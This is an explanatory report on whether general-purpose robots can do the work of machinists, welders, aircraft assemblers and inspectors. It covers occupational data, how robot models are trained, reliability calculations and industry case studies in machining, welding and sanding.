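# General-purpose robots and skilled work in manufacturing and aerospace: what they replace, what it costs, and what happens to jobs and pay

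## Skilled factory work and the robots that might do it

Skilled production workers are factory workers whose jobs need long training and judgement. Machinists cut metal to exact dimensions, welders fuse it, aircraft assemblers fit and fasten an aeroplane's structure, and inspectors decide whether the result is good enough to leave the factory. Manufacturers have used robots for decades, mostly for operations that repeat with little variation. People have continued to do much of the work in these trades because the parts and orders vary and mistakes are expensive.

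General-purpose robots might change that, because they can move to a new task by demonstration, instruction or retraining, without a new machine or a custom program. It takes separate evidence to show that a robot can do a skilled worker's task, that factories use it for that task, and that workers have lost jobs or pay as a result.

### The occupations

Machinists set up and run lathes, milling machines, grinders and other machine tools. *Machinists and Tool and Die Makers*, a profile from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, lists steel bolts, titanium bone screws and automobile pistons among the products they make. Tool and die makers, or toolmakers, build the tools, moulds and dies that other machines use to cut and form metal and plastic.

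Welders permanently join pieces of metal by melting them together. In 2024, 61 percent of them worked in manufacturing, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Welders, Cutters, Solderers, and Brazers*; others worked for building contractors and repair firms, or for themselves. Aircraft structure assemblers fit, fasten and install the parts of aeroplanes, missiles and spacecraft, from wings to ventilation systems. Composite technicians make parts out of fibre and resin, usually by laying sheets of material over a mould and hardening them with heat. The closest category in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Assemblers and Fabricators* is fiberglass laminators, but the match is imperfect because they also make boat hulls and golf cart bodies. Quality control inspectors examine materials and products for defects, and 64 percent of them work in manufacturing, according to the Bureau of Labor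 Statistics' *Quality Control Inspectors*.

Together these trades account for roughly 1.4 million American jobs, a little under 1 percent of the total. The pay figures below and the job counts for welders, aircraft assemblers and laminators come mostly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), a survey of employers. The other job counts and the inspectors' pay come from the agency's occupational profiles.

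| Occupation (United States) | Jobs, 2025 | Median hourly pay, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Machinists | 288,300 | $28.24 |
| Tool and die makers | 56,700 | $30.79 |
| Welders, cutters, solderers and brazers | 416,200 | $25.84 |
| Aircraft structure and systems assemblers | 34,000 | $31.43 |
| Fiberglass laminators (nearest to composite technicians) | 16,200 | $22.54 |
| Quality control inspectors | 602,000 | $23.35 |
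| All occupations | 155.5 million | $24.51 |

The survey leaves out the self-employed, who made up 6 percent of welders in 2024. It also leaves out overtime, shift premiums and the employer's spending on benefits, so an hour of a machinist's time costs a factory more than $28.24. Pay also varies a good deal within each trade. The median toolmaker earns $64,050 a year overall and $78,200 in transport equipment, which includes aircraft.

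"Skilled" describes some of these jobs better than others. It fits machinists and toolmakers best, since they often begin as machine operators and take on harder work over several years, some through formal apprenticeships. Inspectors typically train on the job for between a month and a year, although aerospace and car manufacturers run apprenticeships for some of them. Official sources disagree about how much preparation aircraft assemblers need. O*NET OnLine's *Aircraft Structure, Surfaces, Rigging, and Systems Assemblers*, an entry in a public database of American occupations, places the job in the database's lowest band of preparation, with anything from a few days to a year of training. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that workers who make aircraft products typically need education beyond high school. Aircraft assemblers' pay, the highest in the table, is more consistent with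 the Bureau's description, though pay reflects more than training.

### What makes the work skilled

Precision is part of what makes this work skilled. Every dimension on an engineering drawing has a tolerance, the amount by which the finished part may differ from it. Machinists and toolmakers sometimes work to within a ten-thousandth of an inch, or about 2.5 micrometres. A four-inch steel bar lengthens by nearly that much when it warms by two degrees Celsius. Work at this scale requires both a good machine tool and someone who knows when the part is still warm from cutting, or when a clamp is bending it, and can allow for it.

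Much of that knowledge goes into set-up, which means preparing a machine to make a particular part. The machinist chooses how to hold the metal, aligns it with the machine, and mounts and adjusts the cutting tools. An error during set-up spoils every part that follows. A factory that makes hundreds of thousands of the same part can spread the work of a careful set-up over the whole run. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that precision machinists often make small batches or single items. Set-up is therefore a large and recurring part of their work.

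Other skills depend on the senses. A welder watches the joint and the molten metal and adjusts the heat as the flow changes, sometimes while crouching or reaching overhead in a confined space. Materials inspectors check for scratches, missing pieces and crooked seams by sight, sound or feel. A composite technician has to notice a wrinkle or an air pocket before the resin hardens, since either can weaken the part. Workers find much of this hard to put into words, which makes it hard for a programmer to turn into rules.

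Aircraft assemblers also have to make parts fit, because large structures seldom go together exactly as drawn. O*NET OnLine lists 27 tasks for the occupation, including trimming, filing and bending parts until they fit with the right clearance, aligning sections in jigs (rigid frames that hold them in position), and reworking or replacing anything that does not work properly. Assemblers also install control cables and check their tension. In O*NET's survey, 86 percent of assemblers reported using their hands continually or almost continually, and 31 percent said an error would have very serious consequences.

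Skilled factory work includes responsibility for quality. Inspectors measure parts with calipers, scanners and coordinate-measuring machines, which record the position of points on a surface. The inspectors then accept or reject each part. A factory can automate the measurement while a person remains responsible for the decision. Machinists also measure their own parts, and assemblers check their own installations for fit and defects.

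### A task is not a job

A job is a set of tasks, such as setting up a lathe, that one employer pays one person to do. O*NET OnLine's *Machinists* lists 29 tasks, including calculating dimensions, programming machines, diagnosing faults, designing fixtures and disposing of scrap. It doesn't give the hours spent on each task, and the mix varies from shop to shop, so the times in the following example are only illustrative.

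A machinist in a small shop might start her eight-hour shift with an order for a dozen steel brackets. She spends 45 minutes studying the drawing and working out which surfaces to cut first and how to hold the metal. Writing the program for a computer-controlled milling machine takes an hour and a quarter. She then spends an hour and a half bolting a fixture to the machine's table, loading the cutting tools, and aligning and clamping the first piece of metal. She takes another hour to run the first bracket slowly, measure it, find a hole slightly out of place, and correct the program. The other eleven brackets take two hours, during which she swaps finished parts for fresh metal and watches the machine's feed and speed. Measuring the batch takes 45 minutes. She spends the last 45 minutes clearing scrap, doing a little maintenance, and talking with the engineer about a change that would make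 the bracket easier to hold next time.

If the shop installs a robot arm to swap the parts, the arm takes over at most two of the machinist's eight hours, and less if she still has to watch the cutting. The rest of her job remains. She might use the freed time to set up a second machine, or the owner might find that the shop can fill the same orders with fewer machinists, and the robot itself doesn't determine which happens.

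How much of the work a robot could take over also depends on the size of the order. If the customer wanted 1,100 more brackets after the first instead of 11, swapping parts and watching the machine would take 200 hours at the same pace, while programming and set-up would take no longer. The same robot would then take over most of the machine-side work. Economists use the word "exposure" for the share of a job's tasks that a technology could perform, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Exposure can differ greatly between a shop that makes prototypes and one that makes long runs, so a single figure for "machinists" can be misleading.

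Automation can also change the tasks in a job without changing its title. Some manufacturers have installed cameras and software that check products on the line. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that inspectors at these plants look after the inspection equipment, review its results and make random checks of their own. A plant may then need fewer inspectors for the same output.

### Classes of robot

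The most useful way to sort factory robots is by what has to change when their task changes. For example, a shop might want the arm that loads its milling machine to remove burrs instead. Burrs are the sharp ridges that cutting leaves along an edge, which machinists usually remove with a file or a small grinding tool.

An industrial robot is a programmable arm or similar machine, usually fixed in place and set up for one operation. Even if the arm can do both loading and deburring, an engineer who switches it from one to the other has to write a new program, replace the gripper with a grinding tool, build a fixture that holds every bracket in exactly the same position, and review the safety arrangements.

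A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an industrial robot that can work close to people, typically because its makers have limited its speed and force. A worker can often teach it a new path by guiding the arm through it by hand, which is quicker than writing code. Switching a cobot to deburring would still require a new path, a new tool and a new safety review, because a spinning grinder is dangerous even when the arm moves gently. The ability to share space with people therefore does not necessarily mean that a robot can switch easily to different work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects assemblers who work alongside robots to become more efficient, and says this may reduce demand for some of them.

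A general-purpose robot switches from loading to deburring mainly by learning the new task. A worker demonstrates or describes the task, or an engineer retrains the robot's software on recordings of people or robots doing it. Nobody writes a program specifically for deburring brackets. The robot may still need a grinding tool. It meets the definition even if the retraining is slow or expensive, or the results are poor.

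A humanoid robot is a general-purpose robot with arms and a roughly human build, on legs or wheels. The argument for this shape is that factories already suit human bodies. A robot of about the right height and reach could, in principle, use the same benches, doors, carts and hand tools, so the owner would not have to rebuild the workplace. A humanoid would still have to learn skills such as deburring, just as a fixed arm would, and for a task at a single bench the fixed arm may be the better machine.

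Task-specific robots with learned vision fall between these classes. A welding or sanding robot of this kind uses cameras and a trained neural network to find the seam or surface on each part, then plans its own path. It can handle a part that arrives crooked, or one it has never handled before, without a new program. Switching it from welding to assembly, however, takes the same engineering that an ordinary industrial robot would need. Much of the present evidence about robots in skilled work concerns these machines. Their successes matter because variation between parts is one of the main reasons these trades have been hard to automate. But each robot's flexibility is limited to one task, and a machinist's or an assembler's job contains dozens.

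### Two earlier waves

Programmable machines have changed these trades before, so forecasts about the new robots can be compared with the effects of earlier automation. Numerical control, which spread through machine shops from the 1950s, guides machine tools by coded instructions instead of a machinist's hands. Since 1990, manufacturers have installed industrial robots that took over operations such as welding and moving parts, especially in car plants, and economists now have decades of data on employment and wages from that period.

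## How a general-purpose robot learns a skilled task

Numerically controlled machines and conventional industrial robots follow movements that someone has written out in advance. That works poorly for a job such as driving a small screw with a hand-held screwdriver, where the screw may lean, the screwdriver may sit crooked in the gripper, and the right movement depends on what happens when the parts touch. Developers of general-purpose robots instead record people doing tasks, train a large neural network on the recordings, adapt the network to one job, and let the robot practise that job. The robot then does the job using cameras and sometimes force or touch sensors. Few projects use every step, and some of the best recent test results come from general language models that skip most of them.

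### Collecting demonstrations

In teleoperation, a person moves the robot's arms by remote control. Many times a second, the system records the robot's camera images, the position of each joint and the command that followed. For *RL Token* (2026), Xu, Springenberg and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, an American company that builds software to control robots, collected between 1 and 10 hours of these recordings for each of four precise tasks.

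Teleoperated movements tend to be slow, which the robotics company Generalist attributes to delays, poor views and the operator's inability to feel what the robot is touching. A network trained on slow demonstrations will usually be slow too.

Hand-guiding, which workers already use to teach cobots, avoids some of this, because the worker can feel the resistance as a peg enters a hole. But her body gets in the way of the cameras, and guiding two arms at once is awkward.

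The cheapest recordings come from people working without a robot. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that NVIDIA trained its GR00T 2 model on data that included 100,000 hours of first-person recordings. Generalist has collected half a million hours, or about 250 years of full-time work, with low-cost devices that people wear. These recordings contain no robot commands, so software has to work out how the person's hands moved and translate that into commands for a robot with a different body. Ordinary video also doesn't record how hard the hands pressed, which is much of what a beginner has to learn in many skilled trades.

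### Training the foundation model

Engineers use the recordings to train a robot foundation model, a large neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Training software feeds the network one moment from a demonstration, compares the movement it produces with what the person did next, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Part of the network has usually been trained on images and text already, which helps it connect the word "screwdriver" with the object on the bench.

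Physical Intelligence's model π0.6 takes in up to four camera images, a written instruction and readings of the robot's own position. It outputs a list of 50 commands that covers one second of movement. The robot might carry out the first 20, then take new pictures and get a new list. This lets it respond to a part that has moved, but only at the next update.

Broad training greatly improves a robot's success rate. When Generalist trained robots to service robot vacuum cleaners, a network without broad training succeeded 2 percent of the time. The company's late-2025 model, GEN-0, reached 50 percent, and GEN-1, from April 2026, reached 99 percent. More data doesn't explain all of the gain from GEN-0 to GEN-1, because Generalist also changed how GEN-1 practises and how it runs. In a cleaner comparison, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* kept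 the task-specific data fixed at 5.6 hours and found that models with more broad training succeeded more often.

Some developers want the network to predict both the robot's movements and how they will change its surroundings, as the "world action model" GR00T 2 does. Others rely on simulation, where thousands of virtual robots can practise at once without breaking anything. *This New Robot Could Be The Next Step In Replacing Humans* (Hively, 2026) describes how the start-up Eka trains its system in simulations that include mass, inertia and force. However, small errors in modelling friction or bending can produce movements that fail on a real part.

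### Adapting it to one task

A foundation model can sometimes do a new task without any demonstration of it. GR00T 2 completed 40 of 50 test tasks at least once this way, but a factory needs far more than one success. Developers therefore fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a small set of demonstrations of the job. This slightly adjusts the network's internal settings.

The amount of data needed to teach a robot a task has fallen quickly. GR00T 2 averaged 71 percent success across the 50 tasks with one demonstration per task, and 95 percent with five. GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data for each of its 99 percent results. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports 59 percent success from one demonstration and 83 percent from five minutes of data, on ten short tasks such as twisting the lid off a jar. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics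 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that a few hours and typically fewer than 200 examples are enough to move a model to a new two-armed robot. The tasks differ too much to rank the models by these figures, but the figures do show that teaching a robot a simple task can now take less time than building a conventional fixture for it.

Precise assembly has proved harder to generalise. *Generalizable Robotic Insertion with World Models* (2026) reports a 55 percent success rate for a system that learned to fit together 90 different pairs of parts, compared with 15.6 percent on 80 pairs for an earlier system, AutoMate. Success on pairs that were new to the system was about as high, at up to 56 percent. This is impressive generalisation, but no factory would accept the success rate, and the researchers expect it to level off near there even with more parts of the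 same kind.

### Practising on the robot

A robot trained only by imitation tends to hesitate at the moment of contact. Xu and colleagues found that a robot running π0.6 would approach an Ethernet port, back off slightly, readjust and try again, sometimes several times. They addressed this with reinforcement learning, in which the robot repeats the task and software strengthens the actions that led to success.

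They left the large model unchanged and trained two small networks beside it. A person gives each attempt a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The first network, the critic, estimates how much eventual reward a movement will bring. The reward is multiplied by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step the robot takes, so a success after T steps is worth about γ^T and faster successes count for more.

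The second network, the actor, chooses the next fifth of a second of movement. Its inputs are a compressed summary of what the large model has extracted from the images, the robot's position, and the movement ã that the large model would make. Training pushes the actor towards a movement a that maximises

Q(x, a) − β‖a − ã‖²

where Q is the critic's estimate in situation x. The last term is a penalty for straying from the large model's movement, and β sets its size. Without the penalty, the actor has to search among all possible movements, most of which are useless. Removing it caused the largest drop in performance of any change the researchers tried.

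Each robot practised for 400 to 1,000 attempts, which produced between 15 minutes and 5 hours of data, not counting resets. A person could take over when the robot got stuck, and the software learned from those corrections too. The researchers used practice only for the hardest 5 to 20 seconds of each task, such as the insertion itself, and tested that phase 50 times per task. *A Polish-founded robot that drives screws faster than humans*, an article about the work, gives the number of successes per ten minutes:

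| Hardest phase of the task | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning a screwdriver with a 3 mm screw | 1.7 | 14 |
| Threading a zip tie | 2.8 | 13 |
| Inserting an Ethernet plug | 147 | 400 |
| Inserting a power plug | 136 | 600 |

With practice, the robot's success rate on the screw rose from 20 to 65 percent. On the Ethernet plug, half of its insertions were then faster than any of the human operators' demonstrations. It had started to press the plug in and wiggle it slightly, which none of the demonstrators had done.

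Results were worse when the robot had to do the whole task, including picking things up, because early errors carried forward. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that can't insert an espresso machine's filter because it gripped the handle badly. *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* (2026) describes the same problem with a connector that had one millimetre of clearance. Small differences in how the robot picked up the connector led to arm positions that the insertion software had not been trained on, so the researchers had to train the pickup and insertion stages together.

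Practice also takes up a person's time, because someone has to judge the attempts, make corrections and decide when the hard phase begins. Xu and colleagues think software could take over some of this. An earlier system, described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), also depended on human corrections. When Xu and colleagues gave it the same amount of data, it failed to learn the Ethernet task effectively. It chose one command at a time, which made it hard to tell which of hundreds of separate choices had led to a success.

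### Running it with force and touch

As it works, the robot continuously converts camera images and position readings into motor commands. Cameras are often not enough for tasks that involve a lot of physical contact. When a peg stops moving, it may have reached the bottom of the hole or caught on the rim, and the two can look identical from above. The forces on the peg differ, so a person can do the job by feel, without looking.

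*TacZero* (2026) tests whether a general-purpose AI model can use touch readings without any training on the task. OpenAI's Astra model received the readings as numbers while it directed a robot arm. It inserted a cylindrical peg in 75 percent of trials, compared with about 50 percent without touch. In one trial, the peg stalled while the vertical force was rising. The model took this as a sign that the peg had met the entrance of the hole, and pulled back. With a rectangular peg, it succeeded in only 5 of 10 trials. The cylindrical insertions averaged 349 seconds each, including 239 seconds in which the robot waited for the model to reply.

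A robot's reaction delay matters most when an object slips. DoNews' *从“刷分”打到“补缝”，机器人新竞赛升温* (2026), a Chinese analysis, says a robot's fingers need 20 to 100 force corrections a second to keep hold of a sliding object, while Anthropic's Fable 5.2 model revises its plan only once or twice a second. Even a strong planner can't make up for a missing fast controller, so developers can have a slower model choose the next step, a robot foundation model produce the movement, and a fast controller adjust the force.

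General language models have overtaken dedicated robot models on some tests. They control the robot by writing code, so they may need no demonstrations. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines results from many robot benchmarks, ranks language models first and second. On precision tasks, it found no measurable progress between August 2025 and August 2026, but over the next three months the leading model's odds of outscoring a rival rose 21-fold. Those odds compare models and don't measure the share of tasks completed. The robotics company XDOF tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. The model succeeded 41.2 percent of the time, up from 19.6 percent for its predecessor two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It also unfolded a T-shirt, which other models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

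These systems are still far from production speed. On the hardest real-robot tasks that Playground tracks, the best language model finishes one in ten. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing charges. Playground calculates that another year at the pace of the past three months would bring this to nine in ten, at about 3 minutes and $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, the model would finish about a quarter after another year. Three months is a short period to project a year from, but the recent jump is large enough that a test from early 2026 is already a poor guide to what robots can do.

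### Where it breaks

A robot's larger errors usually come from its grip and cameras, not its arm. Elite Robots (2026), which supplied arms for Generalist's tests, says they return to the same point within 0.02 millimetres. That is about eight times coarser than a machinist's finest tolerances but precise enough for most screws and plugs. But in the screw experiment, the tip of the screwdriver was 10 centimetres from the gripper, so a one-degree tilt moved the tip about 1.7 millimetres, more than half the width of the screw's thread.

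For now, a humanoid with five-fingered hands may be worse at assembly than a pair of arms with simple two-fingered grippers. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that in Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini Robotics 2 with five-fingered hands, the robot unscrewed a light bulb in 92 percent of attempts but succeeded in screwing one in on only 36 percent. Screwing a bulb in requires lining up the threads first. With two-fingered grippers, the same model had an 89.6 percent success rate on precise insertion tasks, according to gmagazine.

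Rare faults are difficult because the demonstrations contain few of them, though broad training helps. When a washer slipped in GEN-1's gripper, the robot sometimes put it down and picked it up again, or used its other hand. But Generalist warns that a robot may improvise in ways the customer doesn't want. A robot that forces a tight part into place might complete the task but damage the part.

Cycle time, the time to complete one repetition, varies widely. GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, while earlier models took about 34. It also packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row and sorted car parts into kits for over an hour without anyone intervening. These are strong results on simple tasks. The practised robot in the screw experiment managed one success every 43 seconds in the hardest phase alone. At that pace, 200 screws would take almost two and a half hours, not counting the time to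 pick anything up.

Robot hands also wear out. Elite Robots rates its arms at an average of 100,000 hours between failures, or more than eleven years of continuous running, but a factory can't use that figure to predict how long a gripper will last. The five-fingered hand in DeepMind's tests can move in 22 independent ways, so it has many small parts to maintain, and its fingertips take the force of every contact. Practice adds to the wear, particularly when attempts fail.

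### How reliable is reliable enough?

A success rate that looks excellent in a laboratory can be poor in a factory, because many products require the same operation hundreds of times. Suppose a robot installs 200 fasteners in a panel, and each has the same independent chance p of being installed correctly. The share of panels without a fault is p^200. If p is 99.5 percent, panels average one fault each and about 37 percent have none. If p is 99.99 percent, about 98 percent have none. Real faults often cluster, for instance when a worn screwdriver bit spoils a whole run. At the same average fault rate, clustering leaves more panels faultless but increases the number of faults in each faulty panel.

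Inspection and retries can rescue a mediocre robot. Suppose inspection catches a share d of the faults, and the robot retries each of those once with the same 99.5 percent chance of success. A fault remains if inspection misses it or the retry also fails, so the chance of a fault at each fastener is

0.005 × (1 − d) + 0.005 × d × 0.005

| After a first attempt at 99.5% per fastener | Faultless panels |
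|---|---|
| No inspection | 37% |
| Inspection catches 80% of faults, one retry | 82% |
| Inspection catches 95% of faults, one retry | 95% |
| Inspection catches every fault, one retry | 99.5% |

Once the robot can retry, most of the remaining faults are ones that inspection missed, so a factory would gain more from better inspection than from more retries.

The calculation assumes that a second attempt can fix any fault. If one fault in five is a stripped thread or a damaged hole that the robot can't fix, about 18 percent of panels will still have a fault even with perfect inspection. The share is the same when inspection misses one fault in five, but here staff know which panels to send to a skilled worker. If inspection also wrongly rejects 1 percent of good fasteners, the robot will redo about two sound ones on every panel and may damage them.

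Proving that a robot is reliable enough takes far more trials than most experiments include. *LM-X* (2026) reports 80 percent success in 20 trials of an insertion that required aligning two small screw tips. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent. After n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, so 50 such trials can't rule out a failure rate of 6 percent. GEN-1's 1,800 blocks without a failure support a failure rate below about 0.17 percent, provided Generalist didn't pick the best of several runs. To show 99.99 percent reliability, a robot would need about 30,000 successes in a row, which would take 15 days of continuous work at 43 seconds per screw.

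## Machining, welding, finishing and inspection

Software now drafts machining programs in many machine shops, partly because a programmer can test a program on a computer before anyone cuts metal. Mistakes in simulation don't damage parts, whereas a robot that strips a thread does. Machines have been slower to take over clamping the metal, welding badly fitting joints and judging surfaces, because each task depends on the particular part on the bench.

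### Programming a machine tool

To program a computer numerical control (CNC) machine tool, a machinist or specialist programmer studies a digital model of the part and decides which surfaces to cut first, from which side, with which cutter and how fast. Software then turns those choices into toolpaths, the routes the cutter follows. A toolpath that is wrong by a fraction of a millimetre can leave metal behind, which another pass can remove, or gouge the part, which usually ruins it.

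CAM Assist, from the London company CloudNC, does part of this work commercially. Dina (2026), in *CloudNC raises $20M to expand its AI machining tools*, reports that more than 1,000 machine shops use it and that a machinist still approves and adjusts each program. Modern Machine Shop's *Cutting Part Programming Times Through AI* gives one customer's figures. Total Manufacturing Solutions, a small-batch shop in Florida, needed programs for many sizes of the same part. Its programmers would have spent 45 minutes to an hour on each size. CAM Assist produced each program in under 10 minutes, though every program still needed some optimisation.

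Variations on a single part are a favourable case. CloudNC's chief executive, Theo Saville, estimates that the company's software gets about 80 percent of the way to a working program on most of the parts it supports, but at most 30 percent on parts that are too complex. The programmer still has to work out fixtures, tooling and quality, which take the most judgement. Even so, in one of CloudNC's own examples, an experienced programmer spent half an hour finishing a program that would otherwise have taken four to eight hours.

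The effect on a whole job is smaller. The machinist who made a dozen brackets spent an hour and a quarter of her day on programming, so software that did all of it perfectly would still leave her with six and three-quarter hours of other work. The software may also help people enter the trade. Total Manufacturing Solutions uses it to teach programming to machinists who have done little of it. *Do Not Let AI Erase CNC Apprenticeships* (Tsipursky, 2026) urges shops to use AI to give beginners more real machining experience, and not to confuse automating their tasks with eliminating their jobs.

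CAM Assist doesn't rely on a language model, but language models have improved quickly at this work. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier test in which GPT-4 could do little beyond simple operations such as drilling. *MillBill* (2026) tests newer models on whole parts and introduces a system that divides the work between a language model and ordinary geometric software. A neural network first finds features such as holes and pockets in the digital model. The geometric software chooses the directions to cut from and drafts a standard plan, and the language model revises the operations, cutters and speeds. The geometric software then calculates the toolpaths, simulates the cutting, measures where the result differs from the design and returns the errors to the language model. The system keeps the best of up to three attempts.

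The researchers tested MillBill on 100 parts from an online library and compared it with language models that had to write their own geometry code.

| System | Surface within 0.1 mm of the design | Surface gouged |
|---|---|---|
| MillBill | 97.4% | 0.54% |
| MillBill without its language model | 97.0% | 0.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing its own code | 94.3% | 1.50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing its own code | 83.0% | 4.76% |
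| Qwen3.8-27B, writing its own code | 7.9% | 38.99% |

Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model that a shop could run on its own servers, scored less by itself than the 10.6 percent that uncut metal would have scored. Because the same model runs inside MillBill, nearly all of MillBill's performance comes from conventional geometry. MillBill's lead over GPT-6 Astra is also less certain than it appears, because the researchers gave Astra a budget of $2 per part and no feedback on its programs. At a tighter tolerance of 0.05 mm, Astra scored slightly higher, with 90.2 percent to MillBill's 89.3.

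These scores are shares of surface area, but a shop has to deliver whole parts. One hole out of tolerance can mean scrapping a part whose other surfaces are perfect. A tolerance of 0.1 mm is also about 40 times coarser than a machinist's finest work.

### Setting up the machine

A program has to allow for the shape of the machine as well as the shape of the part. The holder that grips a cutter is much wider than the cutter, so a deep, narrow pocket may be visible from above but out of reach. Let H be the greatest height of the part within the distance that the holder overhangs the cutter, z the height of the point to be cut, and L the cutter's usable length. MillBill treats the point as reachable only if

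H − z ≤ L

For example, a cutter with 50 mm of usable length can't reach the bottom of a pocket that is 60 mm deep and too narrow for the holder. The machinist must use a longer cutter, which bends more, or turn the part and cut from another side. When the researchers allowed MillBill to cut only from above, its score fell to 66.4 percent. Ninety of the 100 parts needed more than one set-up, and the parts needed 430 set-ups in total.

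In a real shop, someone would have to clamp and align the metal each of those 430 times, and MillBill doesn't automate any of that work. Its simulation doesn't check whether a clamp can hold the part or whether the cutter will hit the clamp, and it ignores bending, vibration and wear. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) points out that even a correct program can cause a collision if the fixture or the size of the raw metal changes, and argues for a separate check of the workspace before the machine moves. So software can plan much of a set-up, but the machinist still does the physical work and is the last person who can notice that the metal on the table doesn't match the plan.

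### Loading and tending

Once the first part is right, a worker loads each new piece squarely against the fixture, clears away metal chips, replaces dull cutters and listens for changes in the sound of the cut. Loading is the easiest of these tasks to automate, because an ordinary robot arm can repeat the same movement all day if the parts arrive in known positions.

Even that can take a lot of engineering. Pailton Engineering, a British maker of steering systems, introduced its first cobot in 2026 for induction hardening, a process that strengthens steel by heating it rapidly. According to Robotics and Automation News' *Pailton Engineering expands factory automation with cobots and AI inspection systems* (2026), the company has since extensively re-engineered the installation to improve its accuracy and how it loads components. Pailton is now adding two more cobots, so it evidently considers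 the effort worthwhile.

Hadrian, an American company founded in 2021, builds factories around automated machining for defence and aerospace. American Compass' *Case Study* reports that Hadrian has more than 100 technicians, many of whom it hired with little or no experience. They spend 30 days rotating through the main stations and learning skills such as reading blueprints and measuring. They start at $18 to $20 an hour, compared with a median of $28.24 for machinists, though the median machinist has been in the trade much longer. Hadrian seems to have divided the machinist's job, with software and engineers making more of the decisions and technicians running the stations. The company still needs many workers, and expects its second factory, in Arizona, to employ 350.

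Large customers are paying for more of this capacity. Lockheed Martin (2025) announced an agreement for Hadrian to install a cell of CNC machines, robots and inspection equipment at one of its missile sites. According to the U.S. Navy's *Advanced Shipbuilding 'Factory of the Future' Opens in Alabama* (2026), $900 million from the Navy and $1.5 billion of private capital have gone into a Hadrian factory in Alabama that will make submarine components. Hadrian says the project will create up to 1,000 jobs, which is at least $2.4 million of investment per job.

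The Navy expects the Alabama project to take 18 to 24 months to reach full production, partly because Hadrian has to prove that its components meet submarine safety standards. Training and customer acceptance also take time, according to Manufacturing Today's *Hadrian raises $1.37B to scale US defense manufacturing*, and automation does little to shorten them. Investors valued Hadrian at $7.87 billion in August 2026, according to Reuters' *Manufacturing company Hadrian valued at US$7.87 billion in latest funding round* (2026). The valuation reflects their expectations, so output per worker would be a better test of what the factories have achieved.

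### Welding

A welder has to find the actual joint, which may not be where the drawing shows it, and adjust for gaps between the pieces. Conventional welding robots work well in car plants, where fixtures hold every part in the same place, but ship parts are too large and heavy to position that precisely.

*Visual Sevoing from Lines* (2026) describes an early attempt to solve this with cameras, at the Odense Steel Shipyard in Denmark between 1998 and 2001. Three-quarters of the parts consisted of three flat surfaces that met at right angles, so the researchers concentrated on guiding the robot by the three lines where those surfaces meet. The robot could then handle a misplaced part, as long as the part had the expected shape.

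Path Robotics, an Ohio company, uses AI to handle more variation in welding. Its demonstrations for naval shipbuilding covered poorly fitting pieces, complex joints and different materials, according to Naval Today's *HII signs deal with Path Robotics on AI welding* (2026). Current practice at HII, the American shipbuilder that signed the deal, is a better guide to the state of the trade than these demonstrations. As of February 2026, HII had conventional robots on its panel lines and cobots that welded alongside shipbuilders. People did the specialised, high-tolerance welding on large structures, and HII had no AI system that could do it autonomously.

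Other shipbuilders are at a similar stage. Saronic, which makes autonomous vessels, was starting to bring Path's welding cells into its yard in Franklin, Louisiana, according to Marine Link's *AI Welding Studied for Louisiana Shipyard* (2026). Path has also mounted its welding system on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. WorkBoat reports that the resulting machine, Rove, can walk across a hull and weld without a fixed cell or human set-up. IMPO's *AI-Powered Welding Robot Designed for Shipbuilding, Heavy Construction* describes Saronic as one of the first companies to evaluate Rove.

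Demand for these machines is easier to show than their performance. Path Robotics says it passed $100 million in bookings in 2025. Those orders don't show how many metres of weld the machines complete in a shift or how many welds need repair, which a shipyard would want to know.

Pipes are easier for a robot to weld, because a machine can rotate the pipe under a nearly stationary torch. Novarc, which makes cobots for welding pipes and small pressure vessels, has installed a cobot at TWI, a British welding institute. On both pipes and ships, a welder still prepares and fits the pieces, welds joints the robot can't reach, and repairs bad welds.

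### Sanding and polishing

Sanding looks simple, but a worker continually adjusts the pressure, angle and speed of the tool, and has to stop before cutting through a coating or flattening a curve. Engineers often approximate the depth of material that an abrasive removes with Preston's law:

h = k × p × v × t

Here p is the pressure, v the speed of the abrasive across the surface, t the time it spends in one place, and k a number that depends on the materials and on how worn the abrasive is. Doubling the pressure doubles the depth. On a stiff, curved panel, a small error in the robot's position can change the pressure a lot, so a robot that follows a path without sensing force will sand unevenly.

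GrayMatter Robotics, a Californian company, sells robots that sand, polish and grind. Such systems scan the surface with cameras and adjust the tool's pressure and path as it moves, according to The Robot Report's *Defense manufacturing readiness hinges on autonomous finishing, says GrayMatter Robotics* (2026). I-Connect007 reports that GrayMatter's software uses physical models of forces, materials, shapes and tools, so nobody has to program each new part by hand.

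Life Line, an ambulance maker, provides some of the better evidence that robotic sanding works in production. Its employees told The Robot Report that the robot saved 45 minutes of sanding on each raw truck and 30 minutes to an hour on each primed truck. Life Line said the robots wouldn't replace anyone, because it didn't have enough people to do all the work.

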